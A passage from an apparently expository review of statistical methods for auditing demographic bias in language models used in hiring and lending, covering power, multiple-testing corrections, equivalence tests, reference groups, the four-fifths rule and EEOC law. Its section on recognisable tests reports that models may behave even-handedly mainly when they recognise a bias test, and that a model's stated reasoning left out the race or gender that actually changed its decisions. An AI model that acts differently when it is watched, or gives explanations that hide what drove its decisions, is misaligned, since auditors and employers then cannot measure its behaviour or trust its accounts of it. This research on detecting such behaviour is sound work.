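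| 24 | 2 | 66% | 98% |
| 50 | 2 | 97% | not reported |
| 36 | 3 | 97% | not reported |

These profile counts are much smaller than the pair counts in the first table because the disadvantages are large and because a score from 0 to 100 carries more information than a win or a loss. The hiring test had 24 profiles and two calls per version, so it would have missed a disadvantage of 0.5 about a third of the time. Its results were unstable, as this would predict. Sonnet's immediate hiring decisions gave a p-value of 0.004 on the original 12 profiles and 0.076 on the 12 added later, while Fable's were significant on the first 12 and far from significant on the other 12. In tests with moderate power, the differences that reach significance also tend to be overestimates, because underestimates are less likely to reach it.

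Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three calls each over 50 profiles with two, since the total number of calls is similar and the third call gives a better estimate of the noise. But they assume in their simulation that a name has the same effect on every profile. If the effect varies between profiles, a third call adds less than it does in the simulation, and 50 profiles are the better choice for anyone who wants to generalise to other applicants.

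### Current guidance on error bars

Most of this now matches official advice. NIST's February guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends stating the statistical model behind a result. It demonstrates mixed-effects models, the type Tamkin and colleagues used. These models can separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. They often give narrower intervals than simple averages but require more assumptions. A separate NIST draft on automated benchmarks, open for comment until March 2026, recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication Executive Gov.

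*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to use a power analysis to judge whether a test has enough items, and to balance the number of items and repeated trials against cost. Auditors have to adapt this advice because the document mainly covers tests of ability and excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, which is what a bias audit measures. Miller's suggestion to print the number of clusters next to the number of questions also works well for audits, which should report how many applications, names and scenarios they used as well as how many calls they made.

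In practice, evaluations often fall short of the guidance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 analysis by Messing, which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as those reported.

### Testing many groups

An auditor who compares many groups will find differences by chance. If a model treats everyone alike and the auditor runs 14 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. With 36 tests it is 84%.

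There are several standard corrections. The table applies three of them to five invented p-values. Without correction, four of the five would be significant.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
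| Number significant | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests to set the limit for each p-value. Holm's method tests the p-values from smallest to largest, starting from the same limit and loosening it after each significant result, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. Both keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but Holm's method is the better choice because it never finds fewer differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest p-value within the limit for its rank, then counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. It allows some false positives but is designed to keep them to 5% of the significant results on average, which suits an audit that screens many groups to find those that need a closer look.

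A correction for multiple tests depends on which tests the auditor counts. Morla and colleagues changed their rule after noticing that their original plan would have counted overlapping data twice. Six results were significant under the old rule, four under the new one, and three under a stricter correction. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg to every comparison it makes, so a user can't shrink the correction by reporting only the interesting ones.

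Correcting for multiple comparisons also raises the number of pairs needed. With 14 comparisons and a Bonferroni correction, 80% power requires about 1.8 times as many pairs. For a score of 0.10, that means about 1,400 pairs instead of 784.

### "Not significant" and "no difference"

Correcting for multiple comparisons can hide real differences as well as false ones. None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 comparisons was significant after correction, but in lending, Black applicants' ratings were 0.045 points higher than White applicants', with an uncorrected 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.074. The p-value of about 0.002 would be strong evidence from a single planned test, but with 36 tests, a lone significant result needs a p-value of about 0.0014. The data therefore don't establish that Black applicants had an advantage, much less that the two groups were treated equally.

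Noise can have the same effect, as a study of CV screening shows. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, November 2026) compared two chatbot-style models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, with two "decision models", JEV and Laya, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. Each model gave 572 real CVs from 11 occupations a score out of 100, and the five best in each occupation formed a shortlist. The researchers scored the unchanged CVs seven times, then added a line stating a name, gender, ethnicity or region of origin.

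| Model | Typical variation in a CV's score between runs (points) | Shortlist changed by a rerun | Shortlisted CVs dropped after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 | 29.6% | 24.5% to 50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 | 18.3% | 3.7% to 14.8% |
| JEV | 0.50 | 2.9% | 0% to 8.2% |
| Laya | 0.00 | 0% | 11.8% to 23.5% |

For the two GPT models, demographic edits changed the shortlists about as much as ordinary reruns did, or less. On average, Luna scored candidates 0.33 points higher when they were described as female rather than male, and JEV scored them 0.12 points higher. Only JEV's smaller gap was significant. If Luna scored each version once, its variation between runs alone gives a standard error of about 0.24 points, so a gap would have had to be nearly 0.7 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. As Ul Haq and colleagues say, the lack of significant effects in the GPT models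 doesn't imply that they are unbiased.

The comparison with reruns is also uneven, because a rerun gives every CV in the pool a new score, while a demographic edit changes only the edited CV's score. Reruns therefore have more ways to change a shortlist, which may be why edits seemed to matter less than reruns for Sol. A fairer control would rescore one unchanged CV and keep the other scores fixed. That still wouldn't be enough for Laya, because its answers never varied between runs, yet adding a line moved CVs from nearly every group down the rankings, including the reference groups.

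### Showing that a difference is small

To show that a difference is small, an auditor has to test that claim directly. In an equivalence test, the auditor sets a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in either direction. Two one-sided tests check whether the true difference is above the lower margin and below the upper one. If both are significant at the 5% level, the auditor can conclude that the difference lies within the margins. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within them, since a 90% interval leaves 5% on each side.

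An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that the true score is within a set margin of zero. A small, noisy audit easily produces a non-significant difference, but its confidence interval is too wide to pass an equivalence test. If the true score is exactly 0 and there are no ties, an audit needs about 8.6/margin² independent pairs for an 80% chance of passing, which is 860 pairs for a margin of 0.10 and 3,430 for 0.05. It needs more if the true score is slightly above or below zero.

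Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the effects Lukk found in charity appeals (0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions) and applied them to Black and White job applicants.

| Measure | Black minus White | Margin | Furthest end of 90% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings (points) | +0.047 | 0.090 | 0.084 | 0.029 |
| Rankings, original data (positions) | +0.03 | 0.067 | 0.174 | 0.325 |
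| Rankings, with 12,000 more ranked positions | +0.008 | 0.067 | 0.052 | 0.013 |

The ratings pass, so the data exclude an advantage as large as Lukk's. But the 90% interval, from about 0.01 to 0.084, also excludes zero, so the advantage may be real even though it is too small to matter by the chosen standard.

Only the larger sample passes. The researchers used a different regression for it, but the original rankings would fail with either one. The interval runs from 0.052 positions in favour of Black applicants to a penalty of about 0.036, so the evidence against a penalty is somewhat stronger than the 0.052 suggests. That evidence covers only Black applicants in hiring.

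The researchers disclose that they commissioned the extra data after seeing the first result. This can bias a test, because anyone who keeps adding data until it succeeds will eventually succeed by luck. It probably made little difference here, since the new data alone give an interval from about −0.045 to +0.055, which also fits within the margin. The ratings result is more fragile. The bounds leave out variation between runs, and a standard error about 15% larger would have pushed the rating bound past 0.090.

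Using a margin from an earlier study shows whether that study's effect recurs, but not whether a smaller effect would harm anyone. To find that out, an auditor would need to work out how large a gap would change an unacceptable number of decisions at the employer's cut-off.

### Planted differences

An auditor can also check an audit's sensitivity by planting a known difference and seeing whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this in their triage rankings, measuring differences in standard deviations.

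| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates rise with the planted differences, though all four are slightly low. The analysis couldn't distinguish the two smallest from zero. The dispute is about differences of that size, since Lukk's penalty of 0.067 positions is only about 0.06 standard deviations. An audit with the same number of pairs could therefore have missed the effect it was meant to detect.

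Planting differences in the rankings tests only the statistical analysis, not the prompts. If the models had not associated the names with the intended groups, the analysis would still have recovered the planted differences, but the audit would have found nothing. Gaebler and colleagues checked whether the models in their audit made this association, but Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure it. An auditor could also instruct a model to favour one group slightly and run the whole audit on it, which would test the names, prompts and analysis together.

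## How the choice of reference group changes the score

A larger audit gives a more precise score, but the score still depends on which group's result the auditor subtracts. Suppose a model judges the same applications under names from three groups. It selects 60% of them under group A names, 55% under group B names and 50% under group C names. Group B scores 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05 against A and +0.05 against C. The average of the three rates is 55%, so B scores 0 against the average. From the same data, an auditor could report that the model disfavours B, favours B or is neutral towards B.

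| Reference | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (60%) | 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Group B (55%) | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Group C (50%) | +0.10 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Average of the three (55%) | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Same applications without a name (65%) | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 |

A new reference adds the same constant to every score:

score against new reference = score against old reference + (old reference's rate − new reference's rate)

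Changing the reference group from A to C adds 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 to each score. This constant cancels when one group's score is subtracted from another's, so A's score is 0.10 above C's in every row. Readers can calculate the scores against any reference group if an audit publishes each group's selection rate, but not if it publishes only the signs of the scores or only the significant scores.

The statistical significance of a group's score depends on the reference. Suppose the auditor tested 1,000 applications per group and, for simplicity, the results are independent. Group A scores +0.05 against B, with a standard error of 0.022 (p ≈ 0.02). It also scores +0.05 against the average, with a standard error of 0.013 (p < 0.001). The second error is smaller because the average draws on three times as much data as B's result, and because it includes A's own result, which cancels some of A's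 sampling error. Group B differs significantly from both A and C, but its score against the average is 0.

A small reference group makes every score imprecise. With only 100 applications for A, the standard error of B's score against A would rise to 0.051, and a score of −0.05 would no longer be significant. Any error in A's measured rate would also affect every score. If that rate were 3 points too low, the scores of B and C would both be 3 points too high. Several positive scores against one reference group are therefore not independent findings. Tamkin and colleagues compared four non-white groups with the same white applicants, so anything peculiar to the white applicants' prompts would have shifted all four scores.

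### The references in use

Many auditors use a historically advantaged group as the reference and subtract its result from another group's. Gaebler and colleagues used White applicants and men, and Tamkin and colleagues chose white and male for the same reason. Tamkin and colleagues chose 60 as the reference age for convenience, because their regression measured age in standard deviations from the average, which is 60 for the nine ages they tested.

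The choice of 60 as the reference age affects the sign of the age scores. The regression fits a single straight line for age, and Claude 2.0 was less willing to approve older people, so people under 60 have positive scores and people over 60 have negative ones. If the reference were a 20-year-old, every other age would have a negative score, and if it were a 100-year-old, every other age would have a positive one. Neither change would affect the slope of the line or the scores for race and gender.

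A historically advantaged reference group suits an auditor who wants to know whether a model repeats a familiar pattern of discrimination. It is less suitable when the model treats the reference group unusually, because that group's score is always 0. If a model selected 50% of White men and 60% of each of five other groups, the auditor would report a score of +0.10 for each of those five groups. It would be clearer to report that the model selected White men at a lower rate than every other group.

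Using the average of all groups as the reference avoids this problem. In their study of misread sentences, Kohankhaki and colleagues subtracted the mean error rate across six racial groups from each group's own rate. This gave White people a score too, which showed that sentences about them had an unusually high error rate.

Scores against the average add up to zero, so if one group has a positive score, at least one other has a negative one. They are also smaller than ordinary mean differences, because each group is part of its own reference. Group A is 5 points above the average of all three groups but 7.5 points above the average of B and C. With only two groups, a score against the average is half the ordinary mean difference.

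The average also depends on which groups the auditor includes. If the auditor adds a group D with a selection rate of 75%, the average rises to 60% and B's score falls from 0 to −0.05, even though the model's decisions about B haven't changed.

A third choice is the group with the highest selection rate. Morla and colleagues calculated flip rates in AgentFairBench against both this group and White men. The largest flip rate was 25.0% against the group with the highest selection rate and 20.8% against White men.

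Choosing the highest group as the reference after seeing the data exaggerates gaps, because that group's measured rate is probably high partly by chance. Suppose A, B and C all had a true selection rate of 55%, and the auditor tested 100 independent applications for each. Each measured rate would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the highest would on average be 8.4 points above the lowest. The 10-point gap between A and C would then be weak evidence of any difference. The auditor can avoid the problem by naming the reference group in advance, or by using half of the applications to find the highest group and the other half to measure the gaps. If a rule requires the highest group as the reference, an auditor running a randomization test should identify the highest group again after each shuffle.

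### An application without a name or cue

The reference can also be an application that gives no hint of the applicant's group. In the police-dispatch audit, Guey and colleagues used this kind of reference for race and religion but not for gender. A caller described a suspect as a Black man in one version and gave no racial description in the other. For gender, they compared a version with a woman to one with a man.

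A positive score for race means that the words "Black man" made the response more urgent than no description did. It doesn't show that the model treats Black suspects differently from White ones. Suppose that any racial description makes a call sound more specific and raises its priority by 0.2 levels. Black and White suspects would then both score +0.2. A third version of the call, with a White suspect, would separate the effect of mentioning any race from the effect of which race is mentioned. The gender scores don't have this problem, since both versions mention a gender, but they can't show whether mentioning either gender changes the response.

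Ul Haq and colleagues used both kinds of reference in their study of CV screening. They compared candidates' scores with those of a reference group, such as White candidates, but compared candidates' ranks with the rank of the unchanged CV. The table shows, for each of the two decision models, how many places a CV moved when the researchers added a name. A negative number means the CV fell. The columns headed "against a White name" subtract the White figure from each of the others.

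| Name added | JEV, against unchanged CV | JEV, against a White name | Laya, against unchanged CV | Laya, against a White name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.24 | 0 | −1.54 | 0 |
| Black | +0.03 | +0.27 | −2.00 | −0.46 |
| Asian | −0.38 | −0.14 | −1.17 | +0.37 |
| Hispanic | −0.06 | +0.18 | −1.56 | −0.02 |

With Laya, CVs with Asian names fell by a statistically significant 1.17 places, which was less than for any other group. On its own, that figure could be misread as discrimination against Asian candidates. Adding a name lowered a CV by about 1.6 places on average, and the differences between groups were much smaller. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore advise readers to compare each group's change in rank with the reference group's, so that the White name acts as a control edit for the effect of adding a name.

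The comparison with the unchanged CV is still useful to an employer deciding whether to remove names before screening, because it shows how the ranking of named CVs would change. It would be most relevant if some CVs had names and others didn't, because Laya would put the named ones at a disadvantage whatever the candidates' race.

### No reference group

An auditor can avoid choosing a reference by subtracting the lowest selection rate from the highest. In the three-group example, this gives 0.10. Li and colleagues used this measure for their simulated characters' decisions, such as whether to evacuate before a flood. The result doesn't show which group has the highest rate, so auditors have to report the rates as well.

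As with AgentFairBench's score ranges, random variation produces a larger gap between the highest and lowest groups when there are more groups. Li and colleagues compared three genders and six races, with 100 characters in each group. If half of all characters choose to evacuate, chance produces a gap above about 17 points in 5% of gender comparisons and above about 20 points in 5% of race comparisons. An 18-point gap would therefore be significant at the 5% level for gender but not for race.

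### The four-fifths rule and Local Law 144

American regulators divide selection rates instead of subtracting them. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of adverse impact. Adverse impact means that a hiring procedure screens out one group disproportionately. Group C's ratio is 50/60, or 0.83, so it passes.

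The ratio and the mean difference can rank the same cases differently.

| Highest rate | Other group's rate | Mean difference | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.10 | 0.83 |
| 6% | 5% | −0.01 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 10% | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| 98% | 88% | −0.10 | 0.90 |

The mean difference is the share of applicants who lose a place, and the ratio is the relative loss. A 10-point gap fails the four-fifths rule when the highest acceptance rate is 20% but passes when it is 60% or 98%. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections, while the mean difference only changes sign. When the highest acceptance rate is 98%, the group with the lower rate passes the rule, yet its members are six times as likely to be rejected (12% against 2%).

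Because each group's rate is divided by the highest rate, adding a group can change whether all the others pass. Adding group D, at 75%, lowers the ratio to 0.73 for B and 0.67 for C, so both now fail.

The ratio alone does not account for sampling error. If six groups all had a true selection rate of 55% and the auditor tested 100 independent applications for each, the lowest group's rate would fall below four-fifths of the highest in about half of such audits. One of Morla and colleagues' 34 combinations of model, task and prompt had a ratio below 0.80. In that combination, Sonnet's immediate hiring decisions, the selection rates were 50.0% for White men (24 of 48) and 64.6% for Black women (31 of 48), a ratio of 0.77. Selecting one more White man would have raised the ratio to 0.81.

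The choice of reference group also changes the headline finding in that case. When White men are the reference, Black women score +0.15, which reads as a preference for Black women. When the reference is the group with the highest selection rate, White men fail the four-fifths rule, which reads as possible discrimination against them.

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires a bias audit when employers use automated tools to classify or recommend candidates. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by race and gender, relative to the category with the highest selection rate, and the results must be public. According to Gaebler and colleagues, the law imposes no obligations when an audit finds a disparity, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. Only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months.

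In an ordinary adverse-impact analysis, the applicants are real people with different qualifications, so a low ratio doesn't establish bias. The direction of the gap can also depend on the cut-off. Among Gaebler and colleagues' real applicants, GPT-3.5 gave top ratings more often to Black and Hispanic applicants, but when the two highest ratings counted as a recommendation to hire, it recommended White applicants more often. Both estimates were imprecise.

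Matched pairs hold qualifications constant, but they can miss problems that an impact ratio would reveal. If an employer deletes names and pronouns before screening, an audit that changes only names and pronouns will give a score of exactly 0. Gaebler and colleagues found that deleting names and pronouns from the real applications had little effect on the impact ratios, and that models could still infer race and gender from the rest of the text. A model could therefore penalise a group through something correlated with membership of it, such as the wording of applicants' answers.

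### The legal standing of the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which have been in place since 1978, as ASE's *What's New at the EEOC* notes. The EEOC now plans to rescind the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the EEOC had not issued one when the article appeared. The EEOC's summary of the plan says it would not affect how other federal agencies use the guidelines.

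The agency had already stopped most enforcement of this kind. In 2025 it told staff to close most pending disparate-impact investigations by the end of September, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive to Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*. Applicants can still sue employers themselves.

In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of an employer's likely intent. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the office would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would also require plaintiffs to show that the practice caused the disparity. An impact ratio from real applicants can't show causation by itself,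 because the groups may differ in other ways. A matched-pair score can show that a name caused a gap, so it would remain useful evidence under this stricter reading.

Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal the law behind them. The EEOC says it can make binding rules under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The guidelines interpret the statute, which itself contains the disparate-impact provisions. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, defends those provisions as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated screening. Burrows argues that under them a screening tool must measure what the job requires, which is as relevant to a model that scores résumés as to an older test.

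Local Law 144 is a city ordinance, so the EEOC can't repeal it by withdrawing federal guidelines. Ul Haq and colleagues still listed its audits as a legal requirement in November 2026.

### Whether zero is the right target

Tamkin and colleagues treat a score of zero as the absence of discrimination. If a demographic trait such as race is irrelevant to whether someone can do a job, changing only that trait in an application should not change the decision. A positive score breaks this rule as much as a negative one does, because favoring one applicant for a job means that another loses it.

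In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang and colleagues object to making this a general rule. They argue that a fair model sometimes has to distinguish between groups. Some of their examples are factual. Draft registration in the United States is compulsory for men but not for women, so a model that gave the same answer for both would be wrong. Others involve values, such as whether it is more harmful to call a Muslim a terrorist than to call a girl one. They built eight benchmarks with about 16,000 questions, tested ten models, and found that methods for reducing bias can backfire by making models ignore differences that matter.

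This is a strong objection to a target of zero for every question put to a model. It has less force in a typical audit of hiring or lending, where the auditor chooses cases in which group membership should be irrelevant. Auditors can accept the objection and still use a target of zero if they first separate out the questions where group membership is relevant. Yang and colleagues, for example, removed medical questions in which the patient's gender was clinically relevant. An audit that kept those questions could give a well-informed model a score far from zero.

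It is harder to settle whether positive scores for disadvantaged groups are acceptable when the applicants are otherwise identical. Someone might defend them as compensation for discrimination elsewhere in the hiring process. Suppose a model passes 60% of each group to a human interviewer, who hires 20% of the White candidates and 18% of the Black candidates it passes on. Then 12.0% of all White applicants and 10.8% of all Black applicants get a job. If the model passed 62% of Black applicants instead, 11.2% would get one, and the gap would narrow from 1.2 to 0.8 percentage points.

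But the model has no information about how the interviewer will behave. If the interviewer were even-handed and hired 20% of both groups, the same preference would create a gap of 0.4 points in the other direction. Defending the preference therefore requires evidence about the whole hiring process, which a score for the model alone doesn't provide. The preference may also benefit applicants who never faced the discrimination it is supposed to offset.

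The US Supreme Court's decisions in *Weber* and *Johnson* permit voluntary affirmative action when an employer identifies a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job category, according to ASE's summary. The measure must be temporary and narrowly tailored, and it must not unnecessarily harm other employees. The EEOC has rescinded its guidelines on such plans, arguing that they conflicted with the text of Title VII and set unequal standards for employees from majority groups. The rescission doesn't itself make voluntary plans illegal, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*.

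A preference that a model picks up in training would be unlikely to meet these conditions, because the employer hasn't identified an imbalance or set an end date, and may not know the preference exists. To defend a positive score as affirmative action, an employer would have to show why that job needed the preference and why it should be that large.

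## Whether a score near zero predicts equal treatment in use

A model that scores zero in an audit may still treat groups unequally in use, because the employer will give it different prompts, real applications and a rule for acting on its answers. The confidence interval around the audit score accounts for the limited number of names and applications tested, but not for these differences.

### Tests that models can recognise

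A model trained to avoid bias may do so most reliably when the test is obvious. In a transparent test, the applications in a prompt differ only in the demographic cue, so the purpose is easy to guess. In a disguised test, other features also vary in a balanced design, so no single prompt reveals the purpose. Lukk compared the two kinds of test by having 14 models divide $10,000 among people appealing for help.

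When four appeals were identical except for names from different racial groups, the median model divided the money equally every time. Grok 4.20 was the clearest exception and did so in only about a third of these prompts. When the claimants also described different hardships, the median model divided the money equally in 2% of the race prompts. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, or from about 1.4% to 4.8% of the $2,500 each claimant would receive in an equal split. The gender gap rose from $25 to $102.

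Some of that rise may be due to chance. Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, so the figures don't show which group gained, and random variation makes them larger. A model that always divides the money equally has no random variation, but in a disguised test the amounts vary with the claimants' stories. Each model received 840 prompts in seven designs, or about 120 per design if Lukk spread them evenly. If the amounts varied with a standard deviation of $500 for reasons unrelated to race, chance alone would produce an average gap of $50 to $60. Shuffling the group labels within each prompt would show how much of the $121 chance could account for.

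Lukk suggests that the models may have realised they were being tested, or may have learned even-handed answers from similar prompts in training. The models may also have been right to divide the money equally, since people with identical needs should get identical sums. Lukk replies that this principle should apply whether or not the comparison is obvious, but the same models produced gaps in the disguised tests. Lukk also argues that the equal division is specific to traits such as race and gender, because the models rarely divided the money equally when the appeals differed only in the cause of the claimant's need, such as a layoff or a drinking problem. But many people would accept the cause as a reason to give more or less, so it isn't comparable to a name.

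A hobby is a better comparison, and Vohra and Ravikiran used one in their ranking tests, which allowed ties. In a separate session, they showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for, first as a multiple-choice question and later as an open-ended one.

| Four applications | Tied | Called a bias test, open question | Called a bias test, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
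| Identical, names from four racial groups | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Identical, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different quality, names from four racial groups | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Different quality, names from one group | 0% | 5% | 74% |

The multiple-choice question inflated recognition because one of its five options was "a test of fairness or demographic bias". The models chose that option for 74% of the sets in the last row, even though those sets contained no demographic contrast. The open question gives a more believable 2% for disguised tests, but it may miss some recognition, and nobody has independently checked the keyword rule the researchers used to score the answers.

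The first two rows show why Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that recognition and identical content can't be separated. The models tied every identical set and called most of them bias tests, even when the applicants differed only in a hobby. They tied none of the other sets and recognised very few as bias tests. A tie could therefore be a reaction to the test or a sensible answer about four equal applicants. An auditor could separate the two explanations by telling the model that a disguised prompt is a bias test and checking whether the score changes.

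For now, we can learn almost nothing about preferences between applicants who differ from a side-by-side test that is obviously a bias test and in which everything ties. This is less of a problem when a model sees one application at a time, because the models described almost none of those prompts as bias tests when they answered in their own words. Disguising a test doesn't always uncover a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised hiring rankings showed no detectable preference between Black and White applicants.

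### Prompts with realistic detail

Test prompts are often much shorter than the ones employers use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models a simple prompt, asking whether to interview a candidate and instructing them not to discriminate. They used real IT résumés and changed the names to signal race and gender. With this prompt, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points for all four open models in the main comparison.

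The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. With details from Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Those gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.

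Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's description contains phrases about diversity, which might have encouraged this, but removing them left gaps of similar size. The largest difference in interview rates was 12 percentage points when averaged over four anti-bias instructions, and 15 for a single instruction.

This is good evidence that a score near zero on a simple prompt can fail to predict the score on a longer one. It is weaker evidence that the added detail created a preference, because a change in the overall acceptance rate can also widen a gap. Suppose a model accepts 95% of White candidates and 96% of Black candidates. If a stricter prompt lowered the first rate to about 50%, the same difference in log-odds would put the second at about 56%, widening the gap from 1 percentage point to 6. Reporting the log-odds for both prompts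 would show whether the preference itself had grown, though candidates would face the wider gap either way.

*Biases in the Blind Spot*, a later study by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), supports the direction of these results. They tested seven models on 1,336 pairings of résumés and job descriptions from the same dataset. They had another model propose features that might affect decisions, then added or removed each feature and compared the interview rates. Every gender gap they report in hiring favoured women, and every racial gap favoured Black candidates, by about 3 to 5 points. Some of these may be overestimates, because the researchers stopped testing a feature early when the evidence looked strong. They also didn't test whether adding realistic detail to a simple prompt makes the gap larger.

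Company details don't always produce a large gap. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gave each model the real company's name, the job title and the location, and the largest racial gap among 14 models was about 3 points. Those prompts didn't describe the company's culture, limit how many candidates to accept or instruct the model to avoid bias. Any of these omissions could explain the smaller gap, as could the choice of models or résumés.

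An employer is unlikely to notice such a gap by reading the model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and neither appeared in its reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

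### Cues other than names

Real applications also reveal a person's background through colleges, clubs and ways of writing. An audit that changes only names can therefore miss bias that these other cues trigger. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni technology network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

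The colleges also differ in prestige, so the researchers checked whether race was responsible. They computed the average difference between the model's activations, the numbers it uses to represent text internally, for Black and White people in Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios. While the model judged the résumés, they shifted its activations along that difference to the midpoint between the two groups. This greatly reduced the preference for the historically Black colleges, which suggests that much of the preference came from the model's associations with race.

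Dialect is the best-known example of a cue that produces different results from an explicit label. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues studied models that expressed positive attitudes when asked directly about African Americans. According to Lukk, the same models made highly negative associations when only dialect indicated race, and training on human feedback seemed to widen the difference. A score near zero from prompts that stated race would have missed this bias.

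Bui and colleagues later found the opposite pattern in German. They compared prompts that said a person writes in a dialect with prompts that showed a passage in the dialect, taken from Wikipedia and paired with a standard German version. Both kinds of prompt produced bias against dialect speakers, but the explicit label produced more, so an auditor can't assume that the less explicit cue always produces the most bias. The study had older models assign jobs or workshops to two imaginary writers, so we can't tell from it how current models would treat applications written in dialect. To test that, an auditor would need to write the same application in dialect and in standard German, and use control edits to separate the effect of dialect from that of unfamiliar wording.

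### Decisions that trigger an action

Software often requires a model to issue its decision as a tool call, a structured command that another program carries out. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether using a tool call changes the result. In hiring, the callback gap between Black and White applicants was −0.2 percentage points when the models answered in text and +1.5 when they used a tool call. The ranking gap with tool calls was only +0.01 positions.

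The researchers conclude that tool calls "change nothing", but the 95% interval for the callback gap, −1.2 to +4.2 points, includes gaps larger than any of the racial gaps in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. The test does rule out a very large effect of the output format on hiring decisions. However, it covers only one command at a time, whereas an agent might search for candidates, take notes and contact some of them before anyone measures an outcome.

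Decision models return probabilities instead of text and are designed for this kind of automation. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested six of them, including JEV, on Tamkin and colleagues' questions. Five of the six favoured women over men by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds. Changing a man to a woman raised the average probability of a yes by at most 1.5 percentage points and changed the model's top answer in 1% to 3.5% of pairs, mostly to yes.

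An application that acts only on confident answers, as the makers recommend, may still treat people unequally. If a woman gets a confident yes and an otherwise identical man gets an uncertain yes, the software may approve her at once and send him to a human reviewer. Havinga found just one pair in which the man and the woman received different answers that were both confident, but that count excludes cases like this.

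The confidence rule can also make the remaining answers more biased. On BBQ questions about gender that lacked enough information to answer, 76% of the people IBM's granite-switch named fitted the stereotype, compared with 85% among its confident answers. Havinga therefore recommends auditing a model at the threshold the application will use. The audit should also specify the exact version, because software that requests the latest JEV can receive a new model without a change to its code.

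Ul Haq and colleagues came closer to a hiring system with shortlists of real CVs, but they did not observe hiring outcomes. They advise employers to audit with their own applicants' data and to repeat the audit after each model update.

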